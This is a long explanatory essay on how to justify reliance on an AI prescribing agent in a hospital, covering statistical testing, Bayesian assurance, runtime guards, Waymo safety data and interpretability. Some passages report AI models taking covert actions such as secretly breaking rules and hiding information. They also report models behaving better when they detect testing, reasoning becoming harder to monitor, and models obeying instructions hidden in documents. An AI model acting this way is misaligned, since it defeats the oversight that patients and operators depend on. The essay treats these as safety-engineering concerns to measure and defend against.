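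For the model's target of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 drafts without a dangerous one, a little over a day's output. For the service's target of 1 in 1,000,000, it gives about 3 million drafts, or three years of operation. If a pharmacist took five minutes to judge each draft, the smaller test would take 250 hours, and the larger one would take about 150 pharmacists a year.

The 95% means that a system worse than the target has less than one chance in twenty of passing. The probability that a system which passes meets the target need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

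The test can also reject systems that are good enough. The hospital's model, which fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, meets the service's target but would pass the test only one time in twenty. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the target.

Testers can allow some failures if they run more tests. To allow one failure, the hospital would need to test about 4,700 drafts instead of 2,995. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests "astronomical" once failures occur, which is true only for strict targets. Kläs and colleagues describe a component that recognises stop signs and may miss no more than 2 in 1,000. At 99.99% confidence, it passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images. Testers must set the allowance beforehand, and if developers change the model in response to a failure, the count starts again.

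Testing alone cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's rate. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, a system has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without one. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so even 1,000 copies running in parallel would need more than a century without a failure to give that same chance for the next billion hours.

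### Conservative Bayesian inference

Authorities certify aircraft based on more than tests. Engineers have also examined the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few faults or none. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with the results of a feasible number of tests.

An assessor who knows nothing about a system might treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, after *n* demands without a failure, the chance that the next 10*n* will also be free of failures is (*n* + 1)/(11*n* + 1), or about 9% for large *n*.

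Now suppose that the assessor has studied the design and is 95% confident that no fault exists. The assessor has no idea how often the system would fail if that judgement were wrong, so the method assumes the worst possible rate for the remaining 5%. A high rate is not the worst, because the tests would probably have exposed it. Nor is a very low one, because it would probably cause no failure in the next 10*n* demands either. The worst rate is in between, at about one failure in 4*n* demands. A system with that rate has a 78.4% chance of surviving the first *n* demands, but only about a 9% chance of surviving the next 10*n*. The chance that the assessed system survives them is therefore at least

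(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) = 0.964

The numerator is the chance of surviving all 11*n* demands, and the denominator is the chance of surviving the first *n*. The ratio is at least 96% for any large *n*.

Most of this confidence comes from the design work, since the assessor starts with 95% and finishes with 96%. With 50% prior confidence, the same formula guarantees only 60%, and with 10% it guarantees 16%. The tests contribute by making frequent failures implausible.

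The hospital could apply the method to its rule that the ward system accepts only text released by both the checker and a pharmacist. A small conventional program can enforce this rule, and engineers can verify the program. If the engineers are 95% confident that the program has no fault, and it then handles 100,000 test releases correctly, the hospital can be at least 96% confident that it will correctly handle the next million, which is a full year of drafts.

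### Where a prior for a learned model could come from

The hospital can't apply this calculation to the model, because it gives no guarantee unless the prior probability that the model has no faults is above zero. The model already writes dangerous drafts, so that probability is zero.

An assessor might instead start from a prior belief that the failure rate is probably below some low level. This belief needs evidence other than the test results, which would otherwise be counted twice. With conventional software, the evidence comes from understanding the design. A supplier of a language model could offer its record with other customers, but that record comes from different systems, as Boeing's evidence from the tanker did. Many customers would also not notice a dangerous draft.

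Dong and colleagues try to supply such a prior for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the classifier's error rate in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur in use. The method relies on the fact that a small change to an image, such as a little more brightness, should not change its correct category. The same is not true of prescribing from written notes, where deleting "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" should completely change the draft.

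A narrower claim is easier to support. Engineers could be highly confident that every draft that reaches the checker is in a readable format, because conventional software can reject any that isn't. They would be relying on that software, so they wouldn't need to know anything about the model. For now, this seems the more realistic use of the method in a mostly-AI system.

### Bootstrapping

Engineers rarely need confidence in a system's whole lifetime on the day it enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a procedure called bootstrapping, in which each period of operation provides evidence for the next. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to justify that first year. Experience from that year then helps to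 justify the second, when more aircraft are flying.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when developers start with justified confidence in the system. The arithmetic supports his objection, because a developer who has no prior knowledge and doubles the total exposure at each stage faces roughly even odds of a failure in each one, and the public bears that risk.

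Koopman also points out that early users face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimate. That is reasonable, but it requires strong initial evidence, because patients in the agent's first year don't benefit from what the hospital learns later.

Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur. When an aircraft fails in service, investigators look for the cause and the authorities can order a correction for the whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. How much safer depends on whether the system has a few fairly common faults or many rare ones.

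### A few common faults or many rare ones

In Koopman's example, two systems both fail once in a million demands. One has 100 faults, and the other has 100,000, each a thousandth as likely to cause a failure. Each system then handles a billion demands, and developers perfectly repair every fault that causes a failure.

| | 100 faults | 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Each fault causes a failure once in | 100 million demands | 100 billion demands |
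| Failure rate at the start | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that a given fault shows itself | 99.995% | 1% |
| Faults that developers repair | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Failure rate afterwards | Almost certainly zero | 1 in 1.01 million |

The system with 100 faults becomes almost perfect. In the other system, developers repair ten times as many faults but reduce the failure rate by only 1%.

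Initial failure rates can't distinguish these systems, but whether the failures repeat gives a clue. If the same few problems recur, repairing them will help a great deal, but if every failure is new, most of the faults are probably still hidden. The hospital should therefore count the dangerous drafts and record the kind of failure in each. Patients' illnesses, medicines and badly worded notes combine in so many ways that a prescribing model may well have many rare faults. At a million drafts a year, the hospital would need a thousand years to reach the billion demands in Koopman's example.

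Assuming perfect repair is also optimistic. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might pass school buses with flashing red lights. The US road safety regulator has since begun to examine whether the software fix worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. By June 2026 the company had a different problem, with a recall after its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

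### Why a benchmark score is not a statistical test

If a supplier reports that its model scored 99.9% on a medical benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers), the score usually doesn't establish that the model meets the hospital's required failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The calculation behind the 2,995 drafts makes assumptions that benchmarks seldom meet.

Testers must draw cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of cases the system meets in use. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's drafts are for patients with kidney failure, and that the model makes a dangerous error in 1 in 20 of those drafts and 1 in 2,000 of the others. Its overall rate of dangerous errors is about 1 in 1,000, and about half of them are in drafts for patients with kidney failure. A benchmark without any such patients would give a rate of 1 in 2,000. At a specialist kidney hospital, where these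 patients might account for 20% of drafts, the same model would make a dangerous error in about 1 draft in 100.

Dong and colleagues distinguish tests that estimate how reliable a system is from tests meant to find as many faults as possible. Red-teaming is meant to find faults, so the share of its cases that go wrong is weak evidence of how often the system fails in ordinary use. In their review, they found only two recent works that took the operational profile into account when testing learned components.

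The target failure rate must also allow for cases outside the tested range. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on every one of them. If their stop-sign detector is meant for German roads, and 5 in 10,000 of its uses fall outside that scope, perhaps because a driver has crossed into France, then testers must show a failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000 instead of 2. The hospital's target for its model is stricter, and under the same assumption it would be used up if only 1 in 1,000 drafts fell outside the tested range. This gives the hospital a statistical reason to have conventional software block every patient and medicine outside the agent's permitted use.

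Somebody must also judge the results correctly. If the judge overlooks 1 in 10 dangerous drafts, as the hospital's pharmacist does, the test needs about 3,330 clean results instead of 2,995. A judge who wrongly flagged 1 safe draft in 1,000 as dangerous would fail even a perfect model 19 times out of 20, unless a second expert reviewed the flagged drafts. A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong too, and when a model is expected to fail only once in a thousand cases, a few such errors can completely change the result.

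The cases must also be independent. A benchmark that describes each of 300 patients in ten ways has 3,000 questions. But if the model's mistakes depend on the patient and not on the wording, the benchmark effectively tests only 300 cases, which supports a failure rate of 1 in 100. Results lose their value if the model saw the questions in training, or if developers tried many versions and kept the one with the best score.

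Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test must reproduce the real environment and that important conditions must stay the same over time. The hospital could come close to meeting these requirements by running the agent on a random sample of current patients without sending the drafts to the ward. Pharmacists would judge each draft against the full record. This is quite practical for the 1-in-1,000 target and would give the hospital far better evidence than a benchmark score.

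### What an update does to the evidence

Those 2,995 drafts are evidence about only one version of the model, with one set of instructions, in one hospital. When the supplier replaces the model, the new version may be better on average but worse for patients with kidney failure. A change to the instructions or the patient record system can have the same effect.

The hospital can repeat the smaller test for every new version. It could save some labour by running both versions on the same patients and asking pharmacists to judge only the cases where the medicine, dose or route differs, as long as nobody used those patients to tune the new version. But it can't repeat three years of operation for every version. A version that stays in service for six months writes 500,000 drafts. Even if none of them fails, the hospital can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 167,000, which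 is six times the target rate. The hospital should at least insist that the supplier never changes the model without notice.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Self-driving cars provide the best public example of statistical evidence for a system that relies on AI. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

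| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Unlike benchmark questions, these miles come from the real operational profile. Other researchers can also download the data.

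The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also studied Waymo's safety independently, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The main figure rests on only 64 crashes, and on mileage that Waymo volunteered. The researchers also had to judge which crashes were serious enough to count, and kept only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' cars.

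The results differ between cities. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The newer company data show no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta in 8.6 million miles. Dividing 3 by the mileage gives an upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles, but the rate for human drivers there is only 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't show that Waymo has a lower rate of serious-injury crashes.

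Critics also question the comparison with average drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some say that comparing new cars that have expensive sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models. The comparison with recent models answers much of the objection about old cars, although Waymo took part in the study.

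There is strong evidence that Waymo's service, averaged over these cities and years, has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street. The evidence doesn't extend to freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or to snow, which these cities rarely get. It also combines many software releases, so it can't establish how safe the current one is. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough. The injury figures also don't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Infobae reports Koopman's complaint that such summaries can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

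Waymo acknowledges that its cars also haven't driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. At the national rate of a little over 10 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it does better, and its record already includes one. *Data*, a tucson.com article about the Phoenix figures, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him. If that death counts, regardless of fault, the requirement rises to more than 400 million miles. To support the stricter target of one death per billion miles, Waymo would need 3 billion miles without a death, eleven times what its cars have driven. For the result to apply to a particular release, Waymo would have to drive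 all 3 billion miles on that release.

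## Deciding how far to rely on the model itself

The hospital has so far assumed in all its arithmetic that the model writes a dangerous draft only 1 time in 1,000. If the hospital couldn't defend that figure, it would have to assume a higher rate, and the same checker and pharmacists would look much less adequate.

| Assumed rate of dangerous drafts | Dangerous drafts that pass the checker in a year | Dangerous prescriptions that reach patients in a year |
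|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

Engineers say that a safety argument "takes credit" for a component when its conclusion depends on that component behaving well. The hospital meets its target only if its safety argument takes credit for the model, but many critical-systems engineers think it shouldn't take any.

### Safe use of AI and safe AI

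*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) separates two aims that people often confuse. Safe AI means the model itself is safe, so engineers must assure it as strictly as any other safety-critical software. Safe use of AI means something else keeps the system safe, no matter how the model behaves.

Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a modern car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use as much AI as the designers like, because a separate function prevents collisions. That function could use radar and simple rules, and the car could stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. If the AI misbehaves, it triggers the safety functions too often and makes the car unreliable, which is a much easier problem than a dangerous car. They also argue that insisting on safe AI wastes AI's strengths, because the techniques that engineers know how to assure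 are less capable.

The example makes safe use look easier than it is. Ordinary roads have no cables in them, and Winther and Fredriksen consider only physical systems, not the people who work with them. A hospital also can't separate reliability from safety so neatly. If the checker blocks a correct but unusual dose, a patient may go without treatment, which the hospital listed as a separate loss.

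Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability and trustworthiness perspectives are closely related to these two aims. They place the perspectives on a spectrum of how much the safety argument relies on the learned components, from not at all (pure dependability) to fully (pure trustworthiness). They work near the dependability end but concede that both perspectives have merit when applied well. They object that trustworthiness work often lacks a realistic assessment of what harm is possible and how much confidence that harm calls for.

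### Software of uncertain origin

Critical-systems engineers have already had to use software components they couldn't fully examine. They call such a component SOUP, for software of unknown (or uncertain) pedigree. The medical device standard IEC 62304 has its own version of the term. According to LIMSWiki's *Software of unknown pedigree*, this version includes generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device. A general-purpose language model fits that description well. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a study of the problem commissioned by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Bloomfield and Rushby say their approach to AI is very similar to the methods engineers developed for SOUP.

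According to the ELISA project (2021), which works on the use of Linux in safety applications, the user of such software must find out about its known bugs, analyse them, and show that they don't affect the system's safety. The user must also test the software, and any protection against its failures, in the application where it will run.

Engineers have sometimes gone much further. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) describe a programme to qualify existing software for a new safety use. The team reviewed the software's operating history and the problems that had come up since release. It read the design documents, assessed the compiler and other tools, worked out which parts were most critical, ran stress tests and analysed the code without running it. The team did this more to raise confidence that the software suited its new use than to find faults.

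The hospital could do about half of this for its model. It can run stress tests and work out how much harm a bad draft could do. It would learn very little from analysing the code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no line of code contains the rule for a penicillin allergy. A list of known bugs would also be less useful than it is for a conventional program, where an engineer can use a good bug report to find out what triggers the bug and check whether that trigger occurs in the new application. If a supplier reports that its model sometimes invents allergies, the hospital learns that the problem exists but not which patients it will affect.

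When engineers accepted software of uncertain origin, they protected the system against the software's failures. This precedent supports the safe use of AI, but those engineers could also inspect the software, while the hospital can't inspect the model.

### The case for giving the model no credit

Bloomfield and Rushby reach their position through an argument that has five steps when set out in full.

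1. Tests alone can't show that a system meets a strict safety target.
2. The rest of the confidence must come from understanding how the system works, well enough to show that a property holds in all circumstances.
3. Nobody understands a learned model that well.
4. Tuning can't make up for this, because it leaves huge numbers of defects that are each very rare.
5. A safety argument should therefore take no credit for the model, and aligning an opaque model, which means training it to act as people want, is an intractable problem.

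The argument holds for aircraft-like targets if its premises are true. But there are serious objections to each premise, and they support different conclusions.

### Targets that tests can reach

The need for understanding depends on how strict the target is. Bloomfield and Rushby use a rough scale on which weak assurance supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, modest assurance 1 in a million, and strong assurance 1 in a billion. They suggest "exceptional" assurance, at 1 in a trillion, for threats to human existence. The hospital needs modest assurance for the prescribing service but only weak assurance for the model.

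Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some AI applications that don't put lives at immediate risk. The hospital could claim 1 in 1,000 for its model without contradicting their first two premises if it ran a proper test on its own patients.

Dong and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, a safety argument built on their estimate of a classifier's error rate. They ask what proportion of small changes to an input fool the model. Much research on robustness tests only whether any small change can fool it, and one nearly always can. Dong and colleagues think this is the wrong question, because every practical application tolerates some risk. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground robots.

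Bloomfield and Rushby say that this work meets many of their requirements for an assurance case. They object that too much of its evidence comes from a statistical model of the learned component, and they would also want checks while the system runs. This is a fair objection to relying on the estimate alone, but it doesn't rule out giving the AI model some credit, and the hospital intends to have runtime checks anyway. The method doesn't suit free text, but the hospital can follow its basic idea and credit the AI model with a measured rate instead of a general virtue.

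### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers are trying to develop the understanding that, according to the argument, is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in June 2025 that researchers had begun to link concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons but were still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what such work can do. The researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal step that represented Texas between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced that step with its equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is real evidence about a mechanism, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they predicted. But they reported that their method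 gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even if interpretability succeeded completely on every prompt studied, it would explain only those prompts. The argument for relying on the model has to cover every draft it might write, including those for patients nobody has thought of. For now, interpretability is much more useful for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If researchers clearly traced one draft in which a patient's surname affected how much pain relief the model recommended, that would show the hospital it had a problem. But a hundred traces without that influence wouldn't rule it out in the year's other 999,900 drafts.

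An easier way to look inside a model is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. A hospital that based its safety argument on readable reasoning could therefore lose part of that argument when it upgrades the model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another group of researchers hopes to get guarantees without understanding the network. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A formal specification states mathematically what counts as safe. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier shows, with a quantitative guarantee, that the AI system's behaviour meets the specification in that world model. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

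For the hospital, the specification might be that no prescription may raise the concentration of a drug in the blood above a toxic level. The world model would have to describe how each patient absorbs and clears the drug. The verifier would then have to prove that a draft prescription keeps the concentration below the limit, or release the draft only if the calculated risk was small enough.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found most AI safety plans weak but treated this proposal as an exception. They still thought it covered only three of the eight steps of traditional practice. It did not explicitly address hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest parts and the most likely to fail. In June 2025 they described the proposals as speculative.

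The patient who lost 20 kg after staff last weighed her illustrates their criticism. A verifier could correctly prove that her dose was safe for the weight in the record, but she would still get an overdose. The method could work sooner for narrower questions, such as whether an infusion schedule ever exceeds a fixed hourly limit. If each draft passed through the verifier, it would be a very good outside check, so it would do little to show that the model itself deserves credit.

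### What training can achieve

The premise about rare defects rests on an account of how suppliers make language models. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that everything a language model produces is a "hallucination", in the sense that it generates text instead of looking it up. Further training teaches the model to suppress useless and harmful hallucinations, but they expect this training to miss a great many because there are so many ways to go wrong.

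Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no one can predict when the training will hold and when it will fail, though they don't deny that it works. In one test they describe, a user asked ChatGPT to imagine that it was an assistance robot watching a woman leave a supermarket with several bags and reach for a small child's hand as they approach the car park. ChatGPT explained why it would be better to offer to carry some bags than to take the child's hand. Bloomfield and Rushby call its ethical sensitivity remarkable.

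Some measured gains have been large. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The researchers trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

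This is a better reply to Bloomfield and Rushby than the size of the drop suggests. In Koopman's example, a model with 100,000 rare faults would hardly improve if developers could remove only the defects they had already seen. But here the training reduced bad behaviour in situations it hadn't covered, so a single change must have affected many possible failures.

The result also has two weaknesses as evidence for a safety argument. Some serious failures remained, and the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely, so the rate of covert actions outside the tests could be higher than 0.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that tuning a model for a specific purpose can have the broader effect of accidentally weakening its protections, so a hospital that tuned its model to write in the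 house style would need to repeat its safety tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that minor failures might become less frequent as models improved, but they saw little reason to expect a significant decline in serious ones. The hospital can test this on its own drafts if it counts dangerous errors separately from trivial ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby's premises support the claim that nobody can currently demonstrate, to a strict standard, that an opaque model is aligned, but not their stronger claim that alignment is intractable. A supplier might still make a model behave much better without being able to prove it, and patients would benefit. With the same checker and pharmacists, a model that wrote dangerous drafts 1 time in 1,000 would harm nine fewer patients a year than one that did so 1 time in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby urge developers to stop trying to align models in pursuit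 of safe AI, yet in the same paper they call efforts to reduce hallucinations by tuning "welcome and necessary", which is better advice.

### Work that nobody can check from outside

Using AI safely poses a particular difficulty because an outside check requires a definition of correct output and something competent to recognise it, and open-ended work may have neither.

Bloomfield and Rushby give several examples. If someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, a guard may be unable to determine whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. A simulator can check most aircraft designs, but it may fail on one whose left and right sides differ. For strategies in games or in the real world, there may be no reliable method of analysis, so the only automatic check is another AI system.

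The hospital has a small version of the same problem. Its checker tests doses against limits, so it can reject a tenfold overdose. It can't determine whether the doctor's notes point to a bacterial or viral infection, or which of two permitted drugs suits a patient better. If the model chooses a dangerous drug at a normal dose, only the pharmacist can stop it.

Losing one check makes the requirement on the model a hundred times stricter. Because the pharmacists miss 1 in 10, the hospital could tolerate only ten drafts a year with a dangerous choice of drug, or 1 in 100,000, and that would leave no allowance for any other kind of error. To show that rate by testing, the hospital would need about 300,000 drafts with no such error, which is nearly four months of output.

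A fairly poor model can be acceptable when outside checks are good, but when they are weak, the case for relying on the system depends more on the model's own behaviour, and the evidence about that behaviour is no better than before. This is the strongest reason to keep working on safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a system built around a language model can't be dependable without some external checking. If they are right, an organisation that can't find a competent checker has to narrow the task until one exists or admit that it is accepting an unknown risk. The hospital could narrow the task by having the agent draft only after a doctor has chosen the drug.

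### World models and general AI

Bloomfield and Rushby also make two factual claims about AI that have held up less well than their argument. In June 2025 they described language models as "model-free", meaning that the models have no explicit representation of the world and produce text by statistical association alone. They added that the output is therefore unconnected with how the world works, and that we should expect frequent failures. They qualified this in the next paragraph, suggesting that implicit models of the world might emerge from training, though they also cited work that found significant differences between human concepts and those of language models.

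They also wrote in 2025 that artificial general intelligence, which would match people across nearly all tasks, was remote. They thought it required the ability to build and use general models of the world, and that this ability was "not yet in sight". Their report is again not quite consistent, since they also call the timing unknowable and concede in the conclusion that general AI could come soon.

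The Texas experiment already counted against the strongest form of the first claim, and results from 2026 give more reason to doubt both claims. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out by acting, without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up in September. It's hard to see how a system could do that without forming some usable model of each game. The foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is general AI, and a score on games can't settle that question. But Bloomfield and Rushby's word "remote" now needs a better defence than they gave it.

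Most of their case against giving the model credit does not depend on these claims. A model might understand medicine very well and still be opaque, and the hospital would be no more able to show that it would handle the next patient correctly. The evidence could even be worse for a more capable model, if it is better at telling a test from a real ward.

### What the hospital may claim for its model

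The hospital needs to rely on its model to some extent, and it can justify a limited amount of reliance. A workable rule is to claim only behaviour that the hospital has measured itself, on its own patients and on the version in service, and to claim no lower failure rate than the test can support. It should make no claims that depend on the model's motives or on what an attacker will try.

| Property of the model | What the hospital may claim | Reason |
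|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drafts are rare within the permitted use | At most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | A random sample of current patients can show this |
| Dangerous choices of drug are very rare | Nothing near 1 in 100,000 until a test of that size succeeds | The dose checker gives no protection |
| Similar patients get similar treatment | No difference larger than the test could detect | Testers can change one detail and compare the drafts |
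| Its summaries and stated reasons are true | Nothing | The pharmacist can read the record directly |
| It ignores instructions hidden in a referral letter | Nothing | Attackers choose their inputs, so past rates are a poor guide |
| It is aligned | Nothing | Good behaviour in tests may not continue outside them |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest testing for similar treatment by repeating a decision with a different race or gender and comparing the results. They consider it weak evidence, and the hospital should too. A model that never sees a patient's race may infer it from something else, such as a postcode.

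Even when the hospital claims nothing for a property, it should still take that property into account. For example, it should prefer a supplier whose model resists hidden instructions, and test for that resistance before buying. But it can't use a good result to justify less protection elsewhere. It has to design the rest of the service as if the model will sometimes obey hidden instructions.

The first row of the table may also be harder to achieve than it looks, because a model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would usually not pass the test for that rate. If the evidence supports only 1 in 500, the hospital must use that rate in its safety argument. It would then have to halve the proportion of dangerous drafts that its checks miss, or tell its patients that it expects two dangerous prescriptions a year instead of one.

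## Putting independent checks around the model

The hospital can judge whether a draft is safe without knowing how the model wrote it. A program that compares the draft with a table of maximum doses has to be right only about that draft. To prove that the model never writes a tenfold overdose, engineers would have to reason about every patient whose case it might handle.

In runtime verification, a guard checks each case as it arises. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for components that nobody can verify in advance, and F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, also endorses it.

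### Why a simple guard can be worth a lot

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides mainly about aircraft, Rushby argues that checking is much easier than doing. A guard program needs no piloting skill to work out whether the wheels should be down. Its requirements are also explicit, so if it is small, engineers can examine it closely enough to be fairly confident that it has no faults.

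That confidence has a definite value. Let *f* be how often the model breaks a rule, and *c* the engineers' confidence that the guard has no faults. A result by Littlewood and Rushby then gives

chance that a violation gets through ≤ *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the hospital's model exceeds a drug's absolute maximum dose in 1 draft in 2,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the program enforcing the maximum has no faults. The chance that a draft exceeds the maximum and gets through is then at most 1 in 200,000. The formula assumes that a faulty guard never stops anything, which is the worst case. It doesn't require the model and the guard to fail on different drafts, because a guard without faults doesn't fail on any.

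The hospital's dose checker as a whole doesn't qualify, because it misses 1 dangerous draft in 100 and so isn't perfect. Only a narrow rule inside it, such as the one about maximum doses, might qualify. Even then, the guard needs correct data and a safe response when it blocks a draft. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the check and the response both add complexity and can create new hazards, such as when a blocked draft leaves a patient untreated.

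### A guard needs its own picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, or geofence. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and if the aircraft crosses the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over and steers it back. The AI can fly the aircraft in any way inside the geofence, and engineers can assure the navigation and guidance systems by ordinary methods because neither uses AI.

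The guard in this example has accurate information about where the aircraft is and how fast it can turn. Engineers can usually work out from physics how a vehicle can move, so the main difficulty is getting accurate information about its present situation. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a guard essentially simulates each proposed action against a picture of the surroundings. If that picture is false, even a flawless guard can approve a dangerous action.

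A geofence needs only a position, but the guard in a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which is hard to do without AI. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus with its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception.

Independent checks are easier for the hospital than for a carmaker, because database fields hold much of a patient's situation, such as age, weight and kidney results. The dose checker can read these fields directly. If it took the weight from the agent's summary, it would repeat any mistake the agent made in reading it. But a field can also be wrong, as the weight field was for the patient who had lost 20 kg.

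### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then labelled her "other", then a vehicle, then switched between the two for about a second. The label then changed to bicycle, to unknown and, 1.2 seconds before the impact, back to bicycle. The software that combined the sensor data also switched between sensors. Because her classification kept changing, the car never determined where she was going.

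Even a perfect guard would have approved the car's planned path if it had relied on the same picture of the road, because that picture showed nobody crossing.

Rushby claims that monitors would surely have prevented this crash and two fatal Tesla crashes. That is plausible only if the monitor interprets the sensor data separately from the main system and in a simpler way, as he suggests. A monitor that only detected whether something solid was ahead wouldn't have needed to classify it as a vehicle or a bicycle.

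Bloomfield and Rushby say that Uber's method of combining sensors was particularly poor and that developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those either. Research on robustness to small changes in an image doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantees so far cover only relatively simple networks and a classification can be perfectly stable and still wrong.

### Eight arrangements of guards

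Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight arrangements for a system whose AI both interprets its surroundings and chooses its actions. These arrangements use two kinds of guard. A backup guard is conventional software that has its own simple picture of the surroundings and can override the AI. An action guard is also conventional software, but it checks the AI's chosen action against an AI-built picture of the surroundings.

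| Arrangement | How it works | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | The AI interprets and acts alone | Nothing strong |
| Backup guard | Conventional software overrides the AI in an emergency | Protection against the hazards the backup can detect, though it may intervene crudely |
| Action guard | The guard uses the AI's own picture | The guard's logic, but not the system's safety, because the picture may be wrong |
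| Action guard and backup | The action guard deals with many problems before the backup has to | The same protection as the backup alone, probably with fewer emergencies |
| Action guard with a separate picture | A second, differently built AI supplies the guard's picture | Nothing strong, because nobody compares the two pictures |
| Action guard with a combined picture | Two differently built AIs contribute to one picture | Weak assurance for the whole system |
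| Combined picture and backup | The previous arrangement with a conventional backup | Strong protection from the backup, and weak assurance that it will rarely have to act |
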